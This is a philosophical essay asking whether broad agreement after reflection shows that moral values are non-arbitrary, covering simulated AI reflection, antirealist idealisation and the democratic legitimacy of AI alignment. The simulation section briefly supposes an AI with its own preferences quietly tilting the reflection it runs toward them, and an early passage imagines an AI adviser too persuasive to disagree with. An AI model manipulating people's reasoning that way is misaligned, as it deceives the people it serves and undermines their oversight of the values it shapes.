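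### A pill that makes everyone obedient

Suppose a pill makes people sincerely adopt whatever values its maker announces. The maker gives it to monks, soldiers, bankers and farmers in several countries, and they all adopt his values. Their conclusion is robust. It does not depend on where they started, the order in which they heard the arguments or which voting method they used, and they repeat it in private. Learning that the pill caused their view does not bother them if the maker has told them that it shouldn't. Any dissenters who join the group also take the pill.

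Harris describes a second room of potential witnesses in which either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all have committed to giving the same answer. After the first answer, the detective learns nothing from the others. Agreement among people who have taken the pill is similarly uninformative, because they were certain to agree whether or not the maker's values were any good.

The maker of this pill could expose its effect by announcing, as a test, that cruelty is admirable, since everyone will agree with him. Most of the other tests change things that should make no difference to the conclusion, whereas this one changes whether the group should agree with the maker. Researchers could also give some groups evidence that shrimp feel pain and others evidence that they do not. If the groups condemn shrimp farming equally strongly in both cases, they are probably not responding to the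 evidence about pain.

But another pill might make people obey a fixed rule book. They would reject cruelty because the book forbids it, and they would distinguish between animals that feel pain and animals that do not if the book does. They could pass every test on which the testers agreed with the book's author. We would still object that swallowing a pill is not a way of considering reasons. We can object to how people reached a conclusion without knowing whether it is right, but this objection depends on our view of what counts as reflection. The pill is easier to judge than a school system that teaches every child the same way of arguing, or an AI adviser so persuasive that nobody who talks to it for a year still disagrees with it.

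### Choosing what to vary

Levins's reply to Orzack and Sober works fully only if the variable parts of the models include every admissible alternative, and someone still has to decide which alternatives are admissible. He accepted that biologists usually have to rely on a range that seems wide enough, and can then claim only that the models' shared core usually leads to the result.

Suppose eight of ten starting populations come to agree that people have a strong duty to help strangers, and the other two consist of people who care nothing for strangers and never accept this duty. The conclusion is robust only if the organisers leave out those two. Excluding them on the grounds that people so indifferent to strangers cannot reflect properly on the question would assume much of what the reflection was supposed to establish. But if the organisers have to include every imaginable population,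 no moral conclusion will be robust, because we can always imagine people whom no argument would move.

Adding more populations does not solve the problem. Houkes and colleagues write that there is "no strength in numbers here per se". They observe that many modelling frameworks are unlikely to share all their questionable assumptions, but that we still have to find out whether they do. If every population is drawn from people who already care about strangers, a hundred populations would leave the same doubt as eight.

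Schupbach's account makes the choice of tests less arbitrary, because the tests need to differ only in whatever way would separate the favoured explanation from a particular rival. Someone who suspects that belief in a duty to help strangers comes from a religious upbringing can ask for tests on people who did not have one, and does not need people who care for nobody. The organisers could also let opponents of the conclusion choose some of the tests, and publish the list before any results come in, so that nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient population.

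But people can test only the rival explanations they have thought of. In 1700 nobody could have proposed that natural selection explains why parents put their own children first. A committee that had tested every explanation it could think of would have become more confident in the ones that survived, with no way of knowing that it had missed one of the most important.

### When groups reach different answers

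If isolated groups disagree, at least one of them may have made a mistake, but there may also be several equally good answers. Suppose two of the ten ways to spend the fund are equally good and better than the rest, and every group recognises this and tosses a coin to choose between them. Three groups will then agree only a quarter of the time, although none has made a mistake.

The pattern of disagreement can help to distinguish a tie from confusion. If twenty groups all choose one of the same two options out of ten, they are almost certainly not choosing at random. Researchers can then show each group the other of those two options. Groups that see a tie should say they would have been equally happy with it, as the doctors who tossed a coin for the kidney would have been happy to give it to Kofi. If the groups on each side insist that the other side has made a grave error, they are not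 merely breaking a tie. They might still be disagreeing about how to weigh two values when no reason fixes the exact weights, and each side might mistake its temperament for a reason.

Houkes and colleagues describe another use for a failed test. Researchers who study how scientists share information found that a result from one kind of computer model disappeared when they modeled the scientists as exchanging arguments. The researchers then looked for the assumptions responsible, which helped them say when the original result applied. Two groups that disagree about future generations could likewise compare their records to find where they diverged. If one group accepted a claim about population growth that the other had shown to be false, they can correct it and continue. If they diverged because one group's chairman was more charming, they have found an accidental influence that neither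 group could easily have noticed alone.

When people find a tie, they learn that only the choice between the two best options is arbitrary, and they can stop arguing about it or divide the money.

### Finding people who start somewhere else

Comparing people from different cultures can show whether a value depends on a local custom, but not whether it depends on human nature, since they are all human. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that beings as different as humans, aliens and AI systems might all converge on the same ethical views under the right conditions, or humans might converge only with one another because they start close together. If aliens with a very different history agreed with us, we would have much less reason to think that peculiarly human instincts explained our values.

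Even aliens might not be different enough from us. If they had also evolved by natural selection and raised helpless young, Street's explanation of why we favour our own children would apply to them too. Agreement would be more impressive on a question with no obvious connection to survival, such as whether to keep a promise to the dead.

We have met no aliens, so AI systems are the more practical comparison. But today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they probably pick up many human views whether or not those views are right. An AI that had never seen human writing might lack our biases, but it would be hard to tell whether its word for "good" meant the same as ours. This would make it especially difficult to meet Miller's condition that the parties to a consensus must mean the same thing. Teaching the AI about human morality so that we could understand its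 answers would make it less independent of us.

### Simulated reflection

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could give each person "billions of personal reflection processes". Each process would simulate the person reflecting for millions of years, and the starting points and ways of reflecting could vary between simulations. Researchers could then run many of the tests on a single person's values, or perhaps on a whole civilisation's. They could change the order of two arguments while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real life. They could also estimate how much the conclusions vary between runs, and so how contingent they are.

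MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect this to make everyone agree. They argue that if there is no independent moral truth, each person also has to choose how to reflect: how to resolve conflicts between her preferences, how to weigh intuitions against simplicity, and how far she is willing to move from her current beliefs. Two people who choose differently may reach different views even if neither makes a factual or logical mistake. Some people may also restrict their reflection in advance. If a woman instructs every simulation to preserve her religious beliefs, all of them will support those beliefs, but only because she ruled out every other result.

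The runs could agree for other reasons, unrelated to the quality of their conclusions. The same AI might carry out all of them. If it overestimated how much appeals to fairness move people, it would do so every time. Its designers' idea of clear thinking would also affect every run, whatever the starting point. An AI with preferences of its own might tilt each discussion slightly towards them. If the AI built its picture of a person from her emails and purchases, every run would begin with the same misunderstandings about her.

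Running more simulations would not correct such faults. Suppose that 40 per cent of a person's possible reflections would lead her to give up eating meat, but the AI's error raises the figure to 60 per cent in the simulations. With 1,000 runs, researchers would usually get an answer within about 3 percentage points of 60. With a billion, their answer would usually be within about 0.003 points of 60, but still about 20 points too high.

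Harris makes a related point about scientific models. When several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment will end it, their agreement is first of all a fact about the models. To infer anything about the disease, we need reason to think the models respond to the features of it that matter. Similarly, if an AI only predicts what people would say after a million years, its runs are evidence about its model of those people. If it simulated them so completely that the simulated people really reasoned, their conclusions would be results of reflection, though they could still share a bias with the people they were copied from.

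Harris also doubts that Schupbach's account applies to many such models. Climate models commonly divide the world into squares 50 to 100 kilometres across, which are too large to show individual cloud processes, so modellers represent these with rough formulas. Suppose two models with rival cloud formulas predict similar warming. If the difference between the formulas matters, at most one model can be reliable for this purpose, so we cannot explain their agreement by saying that both are. If the difference does not matter, the models were bound to agree, so there was no rival explanation for the second model to rule out. Someone may not know whether the difference matters, but Harris argues that Schupbach's conditions fail either way.

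This may be a fair criticism of Schupbach's conditions, but the person who worried that the prediction might depend on the first cloud formula now has less reason to worry. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* distinguishes such gradual gains in confidence from high overall confidence, which would require showing that every false assumption is independent. A simulation of a civilisation over a million years would contain a vast number of assumptions about how people remember, whom they trust, when they get bored and what changes their minds. Researchers could vary some of these one at a time and become more confident with each success, without ever becoming very confident.

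Researchers could also ask several teams to build AI systems using different data and methods. This would help with faults peculiar to one system, but the systems might still share faults if the teams attended the same universities and used much of the same human writing as training data. Or researchers could have an AI simulate past discussions without telling it the outcome, then compare its predictions with what the participants concluded. An AI that failed this test would be a poor guide to longer reflections, but passing would only show that it could predict what people think after a weekend or a few years of discussion. Its predictions about a million-year discussion could not be checked, because no record of one exists.

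## Whether agreement can matter if there is no independent moral truth

Someone who rejects moral realism may think there is nothing for such tests to find. A detective compares witnesses because there is a fact about who committed the murder. If there is no moral truth apart from what people think and want, a reflecting group's agreement has no such fact to track. Perhaps agreement is then all that we can ask of a non-arbitrary value. A banknote is worth something only because people accept it, and nobody supposes that it has a true value that everyone has overlooked. If everyone accepts that pigs matter after thousands of years of thought, it might be just as odd to ask whether pigs really matter.

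As it stands, this view counts too many values as non-arbitrary. In the earlier example, the same people reflect twice, and unanimously give future generations a weight of 2 out of 10 in one run and 8 in the other. If agreement makes a value non-arbitrary, then both figures are non-arbitrary. But if either group learned of the other, it could explain why it had settled on its own figure only by citing whatever accident made the runs differ. Even if there is no moral truth, that accident is not a reason to prefer either figure. An antirealist who wants to rely on agreement therefore has to say whose agreement counts and how it must be reached.

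### Agreement among all possible reasoners

Michael Smith gave a very demanding answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to show how morality could be objective without any moral facts outside the natural world. Roughly, he proposed that a person has a reason to do something if every fully rational being, including a fully rational version of herself, would want itself to do that thing in her circumstances. A fully rational being has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagines its options vividly, and has coherent, unified desires.

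Smith added the requirement of agreement to keep reasons from being arbitrary. Two people can have perfectly coherent desires and still want very different things, because they started with different desires. If their reasons depended on where they started, those reasons would rest on "an entirely arbitrary matter" (Smith, quoted in Sobel 1999, *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*).

Smith's argument does not support the inference from a group's agreement to its values being less arbitrary, because he had in mind a much larger group than any that could meet. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone who actually exists wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. He calls even this complete agreement arbitrary, because it is a contingent fact about who happens to exist, and in other possible worlds everyone wants something else. He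 had concluded that agreement would have to include every possible being whose desires survive rational criticism. Sobel agrees that Smith needs this, since settling for agreement among actual humans would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

No civilisation can meet Smith's standard by agreeing. Suppose ten billion people reflect for 10,000 years and all conclude that promises to the dead are binding. Their agreement shows that human beings with a particular history can reach that conclusion. Smith's standard also covers aliens, and people who care nothing for strangers. More discussion could never establish that all of them would agree, so Smith needed an argument that rationality itself would lead them to the same desires.

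In 1994 Smith argued that when people debate what is desirable, their beliefs about it change, and that a rational person's desires change with her beliefs. He expected both beliefs and desires to converge as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. He now thinks this argument fails because of a problem he credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath: moral arguments are only as good as their premises. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

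To say which people reasoned ideally, Smith would have to say which premises deserved belief. He can't answer that they are the premises that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because on his theory the agreement of ideal reasoners determines what is desirable. He would be relying on what is desirable to identify the reasoners whose agreement is supposed to determine it.

In the book he said that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he failed to show how to identify either without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. He may be conceding too much about groupthink. Macy and colleagues changed what people saw of earlier answers, and could tell that they were following their party without deciding which opinions were correct. But such a test would not have saved his argument, because neither Shinger nor Shcanlon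 is copying anybody.

Smith has since offered another argument, which assumes no moral premises. Some kinds of things have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for instance, gets its food successfully from its host. Smith argues that agents are also such a kind, that the best agents are those most able to know and do what they have reason to do, and that the same moral requirements follow for every reflective agent, human or not. If he is right, ideal agents would agree because of what it is to be an agent, and a castaway who worked this out alone would have values no more arbitrary than anyone else's. David Enoch objected to theories of this kind in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Someone can always ask why she should care about being a good agent, just as a parasite that could think might ask why it should care about being a good parasite.

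### Reasons that other people do not share

Sobel doubts that the desires of rational people would converge, and also doubts that they need to. Tastes are the easiest cases, since nobody expects every rational person to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith had a good reply: he treated a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that if he preferred wine, the excellent wine at the local wine bar would give him a reason to go there. People with different tastes can therefore agree about what someone with either taste should do.

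The reply does not extend to what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called ideals. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wanted himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Sobel points out that complete convergence would require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share all the same ideals. But some ideals are personal. A man may want himself to dress fashionably even when he has no wish to look fashionable, without thinking that other people are irrational if they don't bother. It is hard to see what argument would give everyone this ideal or talk everyone out of it.

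Smith also cites past moral arguments that ended in agreement. Sobel replies that many succeeded because of factual mistakes, because those who might have objected were unable to, or because the people arguing already shared a culture. Many also relied on religious authority, which Smith himself expects to fade.

Sobel also objects to the idea that arbitrary desires give no reasons. Suppose a woman deliberates exactly as Smith recommends and then learns that other rational people ended up with different desires. On Smith's view, as Sobel reads it, she has no reason to do anything, even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He sees nothing wrong with thinking that his "rationally optional projects and commitments" give him reasons that other people lack.

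This seems right about many of the things people care about. A cellist has a reason to practise tonight, even if she would have taken up the oboe had her school owned one. Nobody would think better of her love of the cello if all her neighbours shared it. But her choice of instrument mainly affects her. If a group is about to settle how everyone will live for the next million years, people who would have preferred something else can fairly ask why their lives should depend on an accident. So even if an arbitrary value can give its holders reasons to act, it may not justify imposing that value on others.

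### Why idealise?

Most antirealists do not require agreement among all possible beings, but many still rely on idealisation. They hold that what is good for Fred is whatever his idealised self would want. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch asked what entitles them to this. We trust an accurate watch over a faulty one because it tracks the time, which does not depend on what either watch shows. A realist can likewise defend calm, well-informed reflection as the condition in which people are most likely to notice what is already true. But if Fred's idealised wishes make things good for him, there is no independent fact for them to track. Antirealists may need idealisation to avoid embarrassing results, such as that a man who mistakes petrol for gin ought to drink it. Enoch thinks that adding idealisation only for this purpose would be ad hoc.

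The antirealist can defend idealisation in simple cases. Fred already wants the diamond and the man with the petrol already wants gin, so correcting Fred's belief about the boxes, or the man's belief that the petrol is gin, helps them get what they want. Larger idealisations are harder to defend because they change what people want.

Enoch's challenge also applies to a group. Most of us would trust a town that opposed the death penalty after a year of hearings more than one that a hypnotist had persuaded to oppose it. If there is no independent moral truth, our reason can't be that the hearings were more likely to find it. We could still prefer the hearings because the townspeople wanted to listen to both sides and would have hated to have opinions implanted in them, but that reason rests on values they already had. A community that prized loyalty to its founder above everything might, just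 as consistently, ask the founder to hypnotise them. If so, what counts as good reflection depends on the values a group starts with, and reflection can't remove every effect of those values.

### The free-parameters argument

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar reason for doubting that people would converge if antirealism is true. People usually become antirealists because they are suspicious of objective moral correctness, and they have as much reason to doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. So the choice of how to reflect, like ethics itself, contains "free parameters", which are questions that logic and the facts can't settle.

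Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who think the best outcome has the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many nobody has had. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that relying on shared human preferences to settle these questions would be like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People who are not utilitarians face further questions, such as whether anything besides welfare matters, and whether the thousandth great symphony adds as much value as the first.

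People can overlook such differences for a long time, because different values often call for the same things. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure is good for people, and another thinks that getting what they want is what's good for them. Both will vote for a new hospital, because illness interferes with pleasure and with getting what one wants. But if technology were far more advanced, the first might want to put everyone into a state of undifferentiated bliss in which they hardly want anything, and the second would consider that a disaster. A group that stopped reflecting after agreeing on the hospital might believe that its members shared their deepest values when they had only agreed about means.

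Even small differences add up. Suppose there are ten free parameters, and any two people have a 90 per cent chance of settling each one in the same way. They will agree on all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and if there are fifty parameters, they will agree on all fifty about 0.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the choices are independent. But someone who cares about simplicity when answering one question may care about it when answering the next, and two people who share that habit would agree more often than this.

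On this view, people's values become less arbitrary when they get rid of factual mistakes and contradictions, and agreement on the questions that facts and logic can settle may be a sign that they have done so. But if a civilisation also agreed on all the questions that facts and logic leave open, reasons could not explain the agreement. The cause would have to be something else, such as conformity, a shared temperament or a rule that kept the discussion going until nobody objected.

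Perhaps human beings are similar enough to answer most of these questions the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely that either almost nobody would converge, or something about the world would draw even aliens and AI systems towards the same views. But they are asking whether people would agree on a nearly ideal future, which they believe is a very narrow target. People could agree to ban torture without settling most of the parameters.

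### Choosing what to value

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealisation but thinks it cannot fully settle what to value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines, and says this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the enhanced version tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the same enhancement. But he would also come to agree with a sufficiently skilled brainwasher, so he cannot decide whom to trust just by asking whether he would end up agreeing with them.

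He considers three ways of picking out the right idealisation. The first is to give everybody full information, whatever they want. But knowing all the facts does not tell a person how to weigh two things she cares about, and she might end up with different values if she learned the facts in a different order. The second is to ask how she would like to reflect. She may be torn about that too, and if we treat her present answer as final, she can never find out that it was a mistake. The third is to ask how she would want to reflect after going through the idealisation. That is circular, and it excludes very little, because people who have been brainwashed can be grateful that they were.

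Carlsmith concludes that each of us has to choose some of what we value. We can treat our idealised selves as advisers, and follow them or not. He expects hardly any of his plausible idealised selves to want to torture cats, so he can reject torturing cats with some confidence even if those selves agree on little else. In this limited sense, a value is less arbitrary if most reasonable ways of reflecting would lead a person to it.

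Other people's agreement gives someone more advisers, and their advice is especially useful if they reached it separately. But even if a thousand of them recommend the world of mirrors, she still has to decide whether to listen. One might object that if no reason settles her choice, it is as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer, but he points out that we toss coins when we don't mind how they land, and people usually mind very much what they choose to live for.

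### Judging values from where one stands

Sharon Street argued that evolution shaped people's values without regard to any independent moral truth, but she thinks those values can still be mistaken. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), she argues that nothing is valuable until someone values something, but that once people value things, they can make mistakes by their own standards. For example, someone who thinks she has most reason to protect her health, and knows that this requires taking a pill, is making a mistake if she sees no reason at all to take it. For Street, a judgment about a person's reasons is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons.

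Street does not think this leads everyone to the same values. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who cared above all about torturing people, would have most reason to torture them. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons, by our own standards, to stop him.

If Street is right, a value becomes less arbitrary for a person as she finds more support for it in the other things she cares about. The woman who recoiled at the hanging of an innocent man can ask whether her horror fits with her concern for honesty and for people who cannot defend themselves. If it does, her horror has a basis in her own values, though she might have had different values if she had grown up differently. Street does not claim to remove this contingency.

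Agreement by itself adds nothing to this support. If two Caligulas meet and find they have the same tastes, neither gains a better reason for his cruelty. Ben's agreement gives Anna a reason only if something she already values makes it relevant, for example if she respects his judgment or wants to live with him on terms he can accept. Talking to him may help her more than agreeing with him, because he may notice a conflict between her values that she has missed.

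### Errors corrected and problems solved

The pragmatist philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher judge values partly by comparing them with what came before. A doctor can tell that a patient with a broken leg is getting better without describing perfect health. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher similarly holds that ethics can make progress away from a problem without making progress towards a fixed goal.

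Anderson applied a similar idea to Britain's abolition of slavery in her 2014 lecture "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress". She argues that power distorts moral thinking. Slaveholders could ignore what enslaved people said, and they profited from believing that slavery was just. When enslaved people rebelled and others campaigned alongside them, those in power had to answer claims they had been able to dismiss. Emancipation then let people see how a society without slavery worked. We can recognise these as better ways of forming an opinion without first agreeing on a theory of justice, much as we can see that a trial was unfair without knowing whether the defendant was guilty.

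Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology. He suggests people first developed it because members of small groups often failed to respond to one another's needs, which caused tension and conflict. For him, a change in values is progress if the new values deal with such problems better. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he proposes taking people's complaints about their treatment seriously and asking whether everyone affected would uphold those complaints if they discussed them while well informed and trying to understand one another.

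On either account, a value is less arbitrary if people hold it because it corrected a particular error or solved a particular problem, since the error or problem is a reason for the change. This can happen long before anyone else agrees. The first abolitionists were a small minority, but they had noticed something that most of their contemporaries had ignored. Kitcher's test does depend on what people would accept together, but a real group's agreement is useful only to the extent that its discussion resembled the one he describes. Anderson's account gives reason to worry about some kinds of unanimity. If nobody in a county objects to how the landowners treat their labourers, the labourers may be content, or they may have no safe way to complain.

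A critic could ask who decides what counts as a problem. A Roman landowner might have said that the problem was runaway slaves and that stronger chains had solved it. Anderson can reply that the landowner was judging in his own interest and had not listened to the slaves. This reply doesn't work as well when two people with nothing to gain disagree about whether it is more important to reduce the pain of wild animals or to save a species. A critic could also ask why ethics should keep serving the purpose for which people first developed it. So Anderson and Kitcher have not eliminated the influence of starting values. But people with very different ultimate values can often agree that somebody silenced a witness or that a prediction turned out to be false, and they can reason from those points of agreement.

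### Doing without convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest giving up the expectation that people will ever agree. They argue that much thinking about AI alignment, including coherent extrapolated volition, depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information and were free of bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get the geometry of curved surfaces. Leibo and colleagues think people can similarly work out an approach to AI safety that does not assume convergence.

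Leibo and colleagues take their title from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a very large quilt. People have thought it fair to divide things equally, or according to need, effort or rank, and Leibo and colleagues do not expect argument to rule out all but one of these views. They think societies hold together through courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise. A woman who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she thinks the judge had the authority to make it, because she is afraid of the police, or because she benefits from the legal system in other ways. She does not have to believe the ruling was correct to accept it for any of these reasons.

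Leibo and colleagues cite research suggesting that some disagreements survive education, information and time to think. This is a good reason to doubt that such disagreements will soon go away, but the evidence comes from ordinary people in ordinary conditions, and the axiom is about ideal conditions. They also say that even the standards by which people establish facts are as culturally contingent as any other norms, which is a much stronger claim than their proposal needs. Someone can think that the number of moons Jupiter has doesn't depend on culture and still doubt that people will ever agree about fairness.

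If Leibo and colleagues are right, we might call a rule less arbitrary when it suits the people who live under it and they can change it as their circumstances change. The researchers would have AI systems adapt to local norms, let communities customise them, and divide authority over them among many bodies. This doesn't require people to agree on values, though it helps if they agree on how to settle disputes.

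The weakness of this approach is that people can live together peacefully under bad rules. Leibo and colleagues observe that it is generally hard to tell which of a culture's rules are important and which are "silly", so a community's own norms may be as arbitrary as any an outsider would impose. They also deny that everything is permissible, and say that people have good practical reasons to defend some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes. But a community that treats its pigs badly may be entirely peaceful, because the pigs cannot dispute their treatment, and asking how people can live together would then not reveal anything wrong.

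### What agreement is still good for

Agreement can be worth having even if it leaves a value as arbitrary as before. If two villages have fought for generations over whose saint should lead an annual procession, agreeing on either saint would save lives and let them plan the event. They would benefit without having discovered that one answer was better, just as drivers benefit from keeping to the same side of the road.

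People can also gain from bargains that leave their values unchanged. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts to recycle and she stops littering. On a larger scale, people with conventional ideas of a good life might take our galaxy and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. But the terms of a bargain depend on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree, and both may be accidental. Some people may also get better terms by threatening to do what others find horrifying.

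Agreement can also contribute to *legitimacy*, the right to make decisions that bind other people. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should determine what rules an AI follows. Proof that certain rules were correct would justify applying them to people who objected. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a moral truth, and how anyone could know it. Steingrüber and Baum say that this leaves a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill it with the political justification that everyone affected had a say.

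Steingrüber and Baum point out that the defense of democracy based on Condorcet's theorem assumes there is a right answer to find, so it is hard to rely on for anyone unsure whether there is one. The argument from legitimacy doesn't need this assumption. A voter can think a new law is foolish and still accept that parliament was entitled to pass it. Similarly, if a company secretly imposed rules on everyone through its AI, people could object even if the rules were excellent.

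The legitimacy of a decision depends on whether people took part freely, knew what they were deciding and had a fair chance to object. A decision made this way can be legitimate even if people would decide differently a second time, though that would make it arbitrary. If the town that inherited a plot of land draws lots for its agenda and then votes fairly, its decision is both legitimate and arbitrary. If a hypnotist made the residents unanimous, their agreement would not make the decision legitimate.

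Steingrüber and Baum do not think that public participation guarantees that an AI's rules are legitimate. A procedure can collect everyone's contributions without being democratic. For example, a bowling tournament whose winner got to write the rules would do this. An AI may also still coerce people who lose a vote. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that expert judgment, public participation and safeguards against one company monopolizing AI may all be necessary.

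Even the fairest procedure can include only people who are alive at the time. If MacAskill's ten billion people agreed, after 10,000 years, on how to live together, their agreement would give them a strong claim to live that way, but a much weaker claim to decide permanently for everyone born afterwards, especially if they knew they could as easily have agreed on something else.
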